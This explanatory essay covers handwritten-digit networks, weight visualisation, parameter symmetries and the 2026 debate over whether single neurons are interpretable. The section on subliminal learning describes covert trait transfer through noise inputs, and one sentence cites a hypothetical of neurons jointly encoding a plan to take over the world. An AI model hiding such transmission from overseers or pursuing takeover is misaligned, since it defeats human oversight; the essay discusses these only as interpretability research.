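LeCun and colleagues deliberately discarded the precise positions of features, and used a 7 to explain why. An image is a 7, they wrote, if it has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. Only the rough arrangement of these parts matters. Their precise positions are irrelevant and could even do harm, because they vary from one writer to another. As its maps get smaller, LeNet-5 has more of them, trading detail about where a feature is for detail about what kind of feature it is.

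"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" estimates that LeNet-5 can read digits that vary in size by a factor of about two, are shifted up or down by up to half their height, or are rotated by up to 30 degrees. Weight sharing and pooling explain its tolerance for shifts better than its tolerance for rotation, which the network must have learned largely from varied training pictures.

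### Error rates then and now

The early results come from different test sets:

| Network | Learned numbers | Test set | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1989 | 10,690 | 2,007 postal digits | 8.1% |
| Convolutional, 1989 | 9,760 | The same 2,007 digits | 5.0% |
| Convolutional with averaging, 1989 | 2,578 | The same digits and 700 printed ones | 3.4% |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers, 1998 | About 937,000 | MNIST | 2.95% |
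| LeNet-1, as tested in 1998 | About 2,600 | MNIST | 1.7% |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 60,000 | MNIST | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 with distorted training images | 60,000 | MNIST | 0.8% |

The 3.4 percent comes from the group's second paper on postal digits, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on those alone was about 4.6 percent, not far below the other 1989 network's 5.0 percent. The design, later known as LeNet-1, made only 1.7 percent errors on MNIST. But MNIST had cleaner images and about eight times as many handwritten training examples, so the improvement from 5.0 percent in 1989 to 0.95 percent in 1998 isn't all due to better networks. The postal digits were hard for people too, and two human readers averaged 2.5 percent errors on them.

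Better training accounts for some of the later progress. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 9,760-parameter network, using shrunken MNIST digits because the original postal images seemed to be lost. The copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. It misread only 32 when he kept the same arrangement of layers but used modern training methods and a simpler activation function.

The strongest evidence for convolution in the table is that LeNet-1 beat a fully connected network with more than 300 times as many learned numbers. But methods without convolution also did well in the 1998 paper. Straightening slanted digits beforehand reduced the error rate of a network with 300 hidden neurons from 4.7 to 1.6 percent, about the same as LeNet-1 achieved without straightening. Support vector machines, which compare a new image with selected training images, had error rates between 1.1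 and 1.4 percent without any information about which pixels were neighbours. Later, a fully connected network trained on artificially distorted digits reached 0.35 percent. High accuracy on MNIST therefore doesn't require convolution, which builds in knowledge about images that other methods have to get from preprocessing, extra data or more computation.

Single convolutional networks have since reached an error rate of 0.25 percent without training on distorted images. The lowest published rate is about 0.09 percent, or nine mistakes in 10,000, achieved by combining the answers of three networks with different filter sizes. The next best group of networks made 17 mistakes. A difference of eight images is weak evidence that one method is better, particularly after so many researchers have tried to improve their scores on the same test set.

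With so few mistakes left, errors in the labels start to matter. In the second postal paper, Le Cun and colleagues traced about half the mistakes to digits that an earlier program had cut out badly and another quarter to wrong labels. Some of the remaining images were ambiguous even to people, and the network misread a few "for no discernible reason". LeNet-5's 82 mistakes on MNIST also included some ambiguous digits, but people could easily read several others, which were written in styles that were rare in the training set.

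MNIST as a whole has at least four wrong labels. If all four were in the test set, a perfect reader would still have an error rate of 0.04 percent, nearly half the lowest published figure. Some of the nine mistakes behind that figure may be correct readings of mislabelled images or reasonable readings of ambiguous ones. Wrong labels can also hide mistakes, because a network is marked correct on a mislabelled image only if it gives the wrong digit.

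People misread about 1.5 percent of the high-school students' digits in the NIST collection. At that rate, they would misread about 75 of the 5,000 such digits in MNIST's test set. The best networks agree with the labels more often than people do, but when people cannot read a digit, it isn't clear that agreeing with its label means reading it better.

### What a person can view

Convolution makes the first layer much easier to inspect. The six filters in C1 can be displayed as six images of 25 squares each, whereas the equivalent fully connected layer would need 4,704 images of 1,024 squares each. Once someone works out that a filter detects left-hand edges, they know what it does everywhere in the picture, and its feature map shows where the filter detected them.

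The filters in C3 are harder to read because their inputs are the averaged outputs of C1's filters rather than pixels. A C3 map that draws on three S2 maps has three 5 by 5 grids of weights. A program can display these grids, but a bright square in one of them means that the total goes up when a certain first-layer filter has responded strongly around that place, not simply when there is ink there.

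Without the S-shaped curves, the layers up to C3 would reduce to a single 14-by-14-pixel template for each map. The curves prevent this, as they do in any hidden layer. In C5, each neuron has 16 grids, one for each S4 map, and its receptive field is the entire image.

LeCun (2010) describes a good visual representation as a hierarchy in which pixels form small edges, edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects. This hierarchy is a reason to stack layers, but the loss function doesn't require each layer to learn the corresponding step. To find out whether a map in C3 detects the corner of a 7, a person has to run the network on many images and see where that map responds.

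## What can a person see in the hidden layers?

The easiest way to look inside a fully connected digit network is to draw its weights. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight for every pixel, so a program can show those weights as a picture, like the ten templates of a linear classifier. Ink on the bright parts raises that neuron's value, which may count for some digits and against others.

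Three published examples of these pictures show very little that looks like part of a digit, such as the bar of a 7 or the upper loop of a 9. People who have never seen such pictures often expect to find these parts.

### Three sets of pictures

Jenna Burrell printed the pictures for a network with 25 hidden neurons. They are patches of light and dark with no obvious subject. Burrell pointed out that the network does not divide the task into steps a person would recognise, such as finding a horizontal bar, a closed oval or a diagonal line.

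The blog post *Neural Networks Learning* (2018) describes such pictures differently, calling its hidden neurons rough detectors of "strokes and other patterns". It trains 25 of them on 5,000 images, following an exercise from Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. Burrell's network appears to come from the same exercise, though the image sizes given for the two don't match. The pictures alone can't settle the disagreement, because a slanting bright patch may look like a stroke to someone who expects strokes.

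The educational mathematics site 3Blue1Brown uses a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and a total of 13,002 weights and biases. The network labels about 96 percent of new images correctly. 3Blue1Brown introduces the design in its lessons, hoping that the first hidden layer will detect short edges and the second will combine them into loops and lines. But according to its *Analyzing our neural network*, pictures of the first layer's weights look "almost random", with loose blobs where the edges should be. Nobody can draw the second layer's weights in the same way, because each neuron has 16, one for each neuron in the first layer, and these have no natural arrangement on a page.

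The network also labels an image of random noise a 5, with high confidence. 3Blue1Brown attributes this to the training, in which every image showed a neat, centred digit and the loss function never encouraged uncertainty.

The third example, *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, comes from the documentation of the programming library scikit-learn. It trains a network with 40 hidden neurons on 21,000 images for eight passes, which takes a few seconds, and plots the weights of 16 of those neurons. The network classifies 95.3 percent of its test images correctly. The plots are grainy, partly because training stopped so early. According to the documentation, longer training would make them much smoother, and weights without structure may belong to neurons the network never used. The plotting code also affects what a viewer sees, because it shows every weight beyond half the most extreme value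 as pure black or pure white.

However, Erhan (2009) writes that first-layer weights trained on digits often look like stroke detectors, and cites work published between 2006 and 2009. Much of that work used first layers trained without labels to capture patterns in the images. A network that has to reproduce a digit must get the strokes roughly right, while a classifier needs only enough information to tell ten digits apart.

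### Why a classifier can do without bars and loops

Ordinary training does not favour hidden neurons that a person could name. Suppose one hidden neuron measured the ink in the top bar, $T$, and another measured the ink in a lower loop, $L$. A network could just as well have neurons that measure $T+L$ and $T-L$. Adding these gives $2T$ and subtracting them gives $2L$, so the output layer can still compute the same scores, at least while both neurons stay on the nearly straight middle part of the S-shaped curve. One picture would then have a bright bar and a bright loop, and the other a bright bar and a dark loop. In a real network, each neuron may mix many more parts than two. (Some researchers think that networks even store more features than they have neurons, an idea called superposition.)

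Small weights also add up. If a digit has full ink in 100 pixels and a neuron's weight from each is 0.05, the ink raises the neuron's total by 5. That is enough to move its value from 0.08 to 0.92, most of its range. But if the largest weights in the picture are ten times bigger, a weight of 0.05 looks almost the same as the grey background. Viewers notice the most striking patch, but much of the neuron's response may come from areas that look blank.

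The same thing happens in the next layer, where each digit's score is the sum of contributions from all the hidden neurons. 3Blue1Brown suggests watching this in its interactive demonstration by drawing a 3, slowly extending it into an 8, and seeing which hidden neurons change as the answer changes.

Evidence against a digit matters as much as evidence for it, because lowering the score for 4 by one point helps 9 beat 4 exactly as much as raising the score for 9 by one point. A 0 has an empty middle, so a neuron that responds to ink there and has a negative weight to the output for 0 is very useful for ruling out zeros. Its picture would be a bright blob, which isn't part of any digit.

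Some of the evidence a classifier can use comes from the way MNIST centres its images, which puts each digit's centre of mass in the middle. A 7 has more ink near the top than a 1, so its foot ends up lower in the image. Ink close to the bottom edge is therefore evidence against a 1, although few people would think of it when describing a 1.

Whether a patch in the weight picture counts for or against a digit depends on the neuron's ten outgoing weights, which the picture doesn't show. Ink on a dark patch lowers the neuron's value, and if the outgoing weight to 7 is negative, this raises the score for 7. Dark patches can therefore be evidence for 7 and bright patches evidence against it, while the same neuron can have the opposite effect on another digit.

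A convolutional network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained in 2017 relies on negative evidence in a similar way. It judges depth from pairs of images, one for each eye, by working out which points in the two images match. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) reports that they traced the signs and strengths of the connections and found that the network worked mainly by suppressing wrong matches with negative weights. They had expected positive weights that picked out the right matches.

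### A second run on the same data

Burrell trained the same network again, using the same images and procedure but different random starting weights, and got a different set of pictures.

Two networks can have different weights and still produce the same output for every input. Reordering the hidden neurons, for example, leaves every output unchanged, and 25 neurons have 25!, or about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, possible orders. Reordering also leaves each of the 25 pictures unchanged and only moves them around the page.

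Another change turns a picture into its negative. If $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve, $a$ a neuron's total and $v$ one of its outgoing weights, then

$$v\,\sigma(a) = v - v\,\sigma(-a)$$

A program can therefore reverse the signs of the neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, then compensate by adding $v$ to the next neuron's bias. The outputs stay the same, but the bright and dark areas of the picture swap. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) counts $2^N$ combinations of such reversals for a layer of $N$ neurons, or about 34 million for 25 neurons.

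Many newer networks replace the S-shaped curve with the ReLU, a function that leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into 0. For these networks, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also derives a rescaling rule. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this doesn't work for S-shaped curves. The scikit-learn network uses ReLU neurons, and its pictures all share one scale, so a faint picture may belong to a neuron with large outgoing weights and a strong influence on the answer.

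None of these changes affects how the network treats any image. If the pictures from two runs still differ after someone has matched the neurons and allowed for reversals or rescaling, training has found two different solutions. How often this happens is less clear than it seems from side-by-side pictures. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks trained from different starting weights end up far apart when their weights are compared in order, but some work suggests that many of them may be close once the neurons are matched. Burrell's two sets of pictures may therefore have more in common than they appear to.

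The same paper cites a proof by Rolnick and Kording (2020) that, under certain conditions, the function a ReLU network computes determines its weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. Where those conditions hold, two networks whose pictures differ by more than reordering and rescaling must give different scores to some images. Those images may not include any that people care about, and the networks may be about equally accurate. In the course exercise, for example, training accuracy is about 95 percent and varies by only about one percentage point with the random start.

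Similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar procedures. If two networks each label 95 percent of 10,000 test images correctly, each makes 500 mistakes. They might make the same 500 mistakes, or they might have no mistakes in common and disagree on 1,000 images.

### What regularisation changes

Regularisation means changing the training procedure to discourage unnecessarily complicated solutions. The usual method adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

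$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2m}\sum_i w_i^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of training images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step then shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its size and also applies the correction from the images.

A weight penalty most visibly affects the weights for pixels that are blank in every training image. Without it, these weights keep their starting values and fill the corners of each picture with meaningless speckle. The penalty shrinks them towards 0, since nothing opposes the shrinking, and the corners turn an even grey.

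The penalty also smooths the rest of the picture. Neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same amount of ink, so the neuron's total depends mostly on the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.9 and −0.5 have the same sum as two weights of 0.2, but their squares add up to 1.06 instead of 0.08, so training with the penalty favours the equal weights. In a ReLU network, the penalty also removes the freedom to rescale neurons, because only one balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights minimises it.

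Too strong a penalty stops the network from learning. *Neural Networks Learning* reports three runs of ten training steps, with training accuracies of 82.7 percent at $\lambda = 0.5$, 73.1 percent at $\lambda = 100$ and exactly 10 percent at $\lambda = 1000$. At $\lambda = 1000$ the outputs presumably hardly depended on the image, and pictures drawn on a fixed scale would be almost blank. A run of 200 steps without a penalty labelled every training image correctly, but the longer training could account for that. The post lists only accuracies for these runs, so it doesn't show how much the pictures changed.

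The squared penalty removes speckle, but the smoother pictures are not necessarily more meaningful, because the penalty does not favor neurons that each stand for one part of a digit. It is exactly the same for a pair of neurons that detect $T$ and $L$ as for a pair that detect $(T+L)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(T-L)/\sqrt{2}$, as long as the outgoing weights change to match. Bilinear networks, which have a different design, have produced patterns that are more consistent from run to run.

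### Learning digits from noise

Random starting weights affect more than how the pictures look. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a digit network, the teacher, three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained it on MNIST using only its ten digit outputs. A second network, the student, began with the same random starting weights but trained without digits or labels. It saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. As *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts, the student then labelled more than 50 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

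Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random starts. The students' accuracy averaged 55.3 percent and ranged from 26 to 76 percent. At each training step, the researchers compared the change that would best match the extra outputs with the change that would best improve digit recognition. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the alignment between the two changes averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78 percent of the steps.

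That slight overlap was enough for the student to learn in about 300 steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap from every step, the student still matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1 percent.

The explanation for the overlap depends on the shared start. The extra outputs and the digit outputs have separate weights and are connected only through the hidden layers. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through a simplified case in which the teacher takes one training step on a digit and the student takes one on a noise image. Let $g$ be the list of errors, $p_k - y_k$, in the teacher's ten outputs. The student's ten scores for that same digit then change by about

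$$\Delta z \approx -c\,M M^{\top} g$$

where $c$ is a small positive number and $M$ is a table of numbers that depends on the starting weights and the two images. To a first approximation, the student's loss on the digit changes by

$$g^{\top}\Delta z \approx -c\,\lVert M^{\top} g\rVert^2$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's loss falls or stays the same even though the student was never given a label. If the two networks had started with different weights, the formula would contain two different tables in place of $M$ and $M^{\top}$, and the loss could rise or fall. The guarantee is no longer exact over many steps, but Li and colleagues argue that part of it still holds.

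Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, looked for the part of the network that has to change. In one set of runs, students averaged 42.3 percent accuracy. This dropped to 15.2 percent when the researchers held the weights between the pixels and the first hidden layer fixed, but only to 38.2 percent when they fixed the output weights instead. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that updating the biases alone also fails to produce the effect.

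The teacher's signal was useful only when the student's starting weights were close to the teacher's. When Chauhan and Shah gradually moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's, the student's accuracy fell towards chance while the teacher's stayed above 90 percent. In another experiment, they averaged the extra outputs of two teachers with different starting weights. They estimated that the average carried as much information about the digits as one teacher's outputs, but the student's accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.8 percent.

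The student's digit outputs were never trained, so their weights were still random at the end. They became useful because the hidden layers feeding them had changed in much the same way as the teacher's. Much of what the teacher had learned was therefore in its hidden weights, as changes from one particular random starting point. A person would not have seen anything like a digit in the noise images or the three extra outputs. With only three extra outputs the transfer is partial, but Chauhan and Shah report accuracy of up to 92.6 percent when there are about half as many extra outputs as neurons in a hidden layer.

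### Opacity of inference and opacity of training

A person looking at Burrell's pictures might not understand what the neurons do, or why training produced these neurons and not others. Søgaard names both problems in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters.

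To find out what makes neural networks hard to read, Søgaard starts with models that people can read, such as a small decision tree, a series of if-then questions. He then adds one property of neural networks at a time and considers whether the model becomes unreadable. Size makes a model unreadable, since nobody could follow a decision tree with millions of branches. Continuous values, nonlinear steps and hidden quantities without a fixed meaning don't make a small model unreadable.

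A model becomes training-opaque by learning in small batches, when the result depends on the order of the examples, not by being large. Even a network with two parameters would be training-opaque, because thousands of images might have changed each one, and the effect of each change depended on the earlier ones. Burrell's second run is an example. Søgaard points out that two networks with different starting weights will be influenced by different images even if they receive the same images in the same order.

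Søgaard proposes the hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. The symmetry detector that Rumelhart and colleagues trained in the 1980s fits this well, since it had two hidden neurons and people could read its weights. But digit networks suggest that readability depends on more than the number of parameters. A network with ten hidden neurons has 7,960 parameters, hardly more than the 7,850 of a linear classifier. Yet a person can read the linear classifier's weights as ten templates and can't do the same once there is a hidden layer. Søgaard could reply that both models are too big to grasp in full, which is true, but people can still understand more of the linear one.

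He also illustrates the size problem with the mistaken claim that a layer with $n$ parameters has $n!$ equivalent arrangements. This is true of a layer with $n$ neurons, provided that each neuron keeps its own weights, but rearranging individual weights would usually change the network's answers.

Lillicrap and Kording hold that the training rule is far easier to understand than the network it produces. Søgaard uses "training-opaque" to describe the history of one particular run, including which sevens shaped a certain hidden neuron, rather than the rule. The two views are therefore compatible, though they seem to reach opposite conclusions about training.

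Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks are hard to describe because most of the information in them comes from the world, and much of the world is a collection of peculiarities. They give the example of balloons, which people know are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. No short rule would produce those facts. In handwriting, the equivalents might be barred sevens, open fours and the personal habits of hundreds of writers. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed versions were not understandable. They recommend that neuroscientists, too, concentrate on how brains develop and learn, because the resulting connections may be just as hard to describe.

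The stereo-depth network shows that some trained networks have short descriptions. Its strategy, which nobody programmed, is to suppress wrong matches. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording, who expect good models where the world itself is simple. Geometry determines how the two images of a scene differ, while handwriting also depends on schooling and habit, so a digit network may well be harder to summarise. Gonçalves and Welchman found their description by following positive and negative weights through the network, which nobody can do by looking at the picture of one neuron at a time.

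## Do single neurons stand for anything?

Besides drawing a neuron's weights, researchers can run the network on thousands of images and collect the ones that give the neuron its highest values. If those images share a feature people can name, such as a curve or a loop, people could use the neuron as a building block in explaining the network.

### Why neurons and not mixtures of neurons

The next layer can use the sum or difference of two hidden neurons' activations as easily as either activation alone, so looking for meaning in single neurons needs a justification.

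In a network with no nonlinear step, there would be no such reason. Write $x$ for the pixels, $U$ for the table of weights into the hidden layer and $V$ for the table of weights out of it, so that the scores are $VUx$. Let $R$ be any reversible way of mixing the hidden values, such as a rotation. Then

$$VUx = (VR^{-1})(RU)\,x$$

The network on the right has different hidden neurons but gives each image the same scores as the other network, and neither set of neurons is more genuine than the other.

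A nonlinear step removes most of this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have totals of 3 and −3, which the ReLU turns into 3 and 0. In a second network, one neuron computes the sum of those totals and the other computes the difference, which gives 0 and 6. The ReLU leaves both unchanged. A later layer that undid the mixing would therefore get 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0, so the two networks no longer do the same thing.

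This makes neurons special for the computation, but they could still mean nothing to a person. One reason to expect them to mean something is that a ReLU neuron can lose information when unrelated properties share it. If one property pushed the total below zero, the neuron would output 0 and pass on no information about the other. Training may therefore tend to put unrelated properties on separate neurons. But it may also tend to put several on the same neuron, since a network may have more properties to represent than it has neurons.

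### Curves, cats and cars

Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier that Google built in 2014 and trained on photographs from ImageNet. Researchers who study it use "neuron" to mean a whole feature map, which is the output of one filter at every position.

Some of InceptionV1's early neurons respond to curves. *Curve Detectors*, an article on the research site Distill, uses them as a test case because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. If every neuron had a meaning, and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, people could in principle explain the whole network piece by piece. The article acknowledges that some neurons have no clear meaning.

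The best-known problem case was neuron 4e:55, in a later layer, which responded strongly both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* (2020) as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. They also described a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. The last layer was worse, and Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret.

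Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates this observation from superposition, the explanation most of the field came to favour. Another possible explanation is that a network's features are perfectly distinct but lie along mixtures of neurons, such as the sum and the difference of two neurons' values.

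### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading unrelated features over the same neurons. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a network needs to register loops, bars and tails but has only neurons A and B. A loop switches on A, a bar switches on B, and a tail switches on both. The next layer then computes three scores and uses the ReLU to turn any negative result into 0:

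| Image contains | A | B | Loop score (A − B) | Bar score (B − A) | Tail score (A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loop and bar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer identifies the features correctly in the first three rows. In the last row, a loop and a bar together produce the same values as a tail, so the next layer wrongly detects a tail and misses the loop and the bar. If loops and bars each appear independently in one image in 100, this mistake happens in one image in 10,000. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only rare mistakes.

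The images that activate neuron A would include both loops and tails, and someone studying them might find nothing they have in common. The pairing is arbitrary, because the network would have worked just as well if loops had activated both neurons and tails only one.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a version with five concepts in two neurons, using intermediate values such as 0.5. It also describes a small network at the AI company Anthropic that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons. The Anthropic work, by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, made superposition the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. If that explanation is right, studying neurons one at a time is mostly a waste of effort, and researchers have to separate the features first. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the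 neurons' values as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

### A V shape

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew his own reading of the cat-and-car neuron. thezvi quotes his account in *I Can See Everything*. He opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, wondered for a few seconds what single thing they might show, and saw that they all contained a V. A cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

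He thought of the V after seeing the images, and people can find a common theme in almost any collection if they try. The description is more convincing if it also fits other images. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its value the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables to the images that activate it, and a dobermann's face and a snail's shell to those that don't. These examples help, but they are weaker evidence than a success rate on images chosen in advance.

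In a revision of 30 October, reported in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata qualified the claim that the neuron is a V detector. He wrote that it still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. This weaker claim leaves open how well the neuron responds to a V that is not part of a cat or a car.

He also reinterpreted the circuit with the dog neurons. In the original reading, the network stored the car signal among these neurons so that later ones could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads out that combination. According to a Chinese news report, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, whether dogs or cars. Researchers misread them partly because they had used a program to generate the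 image that activated each neuron most. ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, so the program tended to add dog fur and faces.

### Retraining InceptionV1

Reinterpreting two examples can't show that the other neurons make sense, so the retrained networks matter more. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in their last layer are easy to interpret. He concludes that the original design had learned poorly in its deep layers and that superposition was the wrong diagnosis.

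Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together. He found that the smaller networks had broader categories instead, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In the most extreme test, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, and all ten neurons were still readable. One of them responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

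Cammarata thinks neurons develop through what he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron learns, it starts to respond to related cases, and then to cases related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1, whose deep layers are still messy, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They too had spread to related cases.

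This account is hard to test fairly. A long enough chain of reasonable steps can connect most pairs of things, so the evidence has to come from watching neurons during training, which Cammarata says he has done. He calls the essay a "working hypothesis".

Other studies of image networks are less favourable to single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that fill gaps in the set provided by individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, another network trained on ImageNet, and compared its neurons with principal components, the mixtures of neurons that account for most of the variation in their values. The mixtures gave explanations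 that were more complete and easier for people to understand. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet is an old design, like the original InceptionV1.

A readable neuron may also be no more important than an unreadable one. In 2018 Google DeepMind deleted neurons from networks and measured how much performance fell. Deleting neurons that responded to something recognisable, such as cats, did no more harm than deleting neurons whose responses were hard to interpret. An explanation that covered only the readable neurons would therefore have left out much of what the networks relied on.

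### The evidence from language models

Most of the later work concerns language models, which are far larger. In a preliminary audit of one called Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimated that about 90 percent of these "poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023 his project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the percentage depends on how much weak activity a researcher ignores and on what counts as one job. A closer comparison is with GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times.

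Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons instead of only counting them. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's behaviour in another Qwen model. A second AI model, given only the description, could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent, which suggests that the model depends mostly on a few strong activations. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons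 are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron is active for both the Gospel of John and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the text that activates this neuron did not mention "John".

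Whether the John neuron has one meaning depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use, such as responding to a coherent set of inputs or playing a single causal role. The John neuron seems to fail the first and pass the second. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

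Nanda also objects that even if every neuron had a clear label, the meaning could lie in a combination of neurons. Hindustan Times gives his example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Knowing what each neuron usually does wouldn't rule this out.

Later measurements also complicate the claim that few neurons matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model has to keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so explaining one prediction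 neuron by neuron would mean examining more neurons in the larger model. Even in the model Goodfire tested, the share was 12 to 18 percent, depending on the method, once the count included a group of neurons that Goodfire had left out.

Theory suggests where superposition is most likely, but it doesn't settle whether single neurons stand for anything. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the channel that carries information between a language model's layers, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the channel than in the neurons.

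Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. OpenAI has held talks with it about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Some of the most enthusiastic public praise for the essay came from OpenAI employees. But part of the case for neurons comes from other researchers. Months before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders.

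### A few dozen neurons and ten digits

Cammarata's experiments on InceptionV1 used photographs and the 2026 studies of language models used text, so none of them tested digits. The evidence from digit networks is mainly pictures of hidden weights, in which some viewers see blobs and others see rough strokes, and the rest of the argument about digits is inference.

Superposition seems less likely in a digit network, because it works best when features rarely occur together. Loops are common in handwritten digits, since 0, 6, 8 and 9 normally contain them. If loops and bars each appeared in 40 percent of images, independently of each other, the two-neuron scheme in the table would fail on 16 percent of images instead of 0.01 percent.

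The neurons in the textbook's digit network may still be hard to read, because the network uses the S-shaped curve, which is almost a straight line for totals between −1 and 1. At a total of 1, for example, the curve's value is 0.731, and the line through its middle gives 0.75. Neurons that stay in this range can be replaced by mixtures of one another almost as freely as if the layer were linear. The argument for singling out individual neurons is therefore much weaker for them than for neurons whose totals often reach the flat ends of the curve.

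The closest experiment reduced a layer of InceptionV1 to ten neurons. If its result carries over, each of the textbook network's 30 hidden neurons would respond to a broad group of related shapes. It may not carry over, because the ten neurons were filters that worked on small parts of the image, and many later layers could combine their results. A hidden neuron in the textbook network has a separate weight for every pixel and feeds the ten outputs directly.

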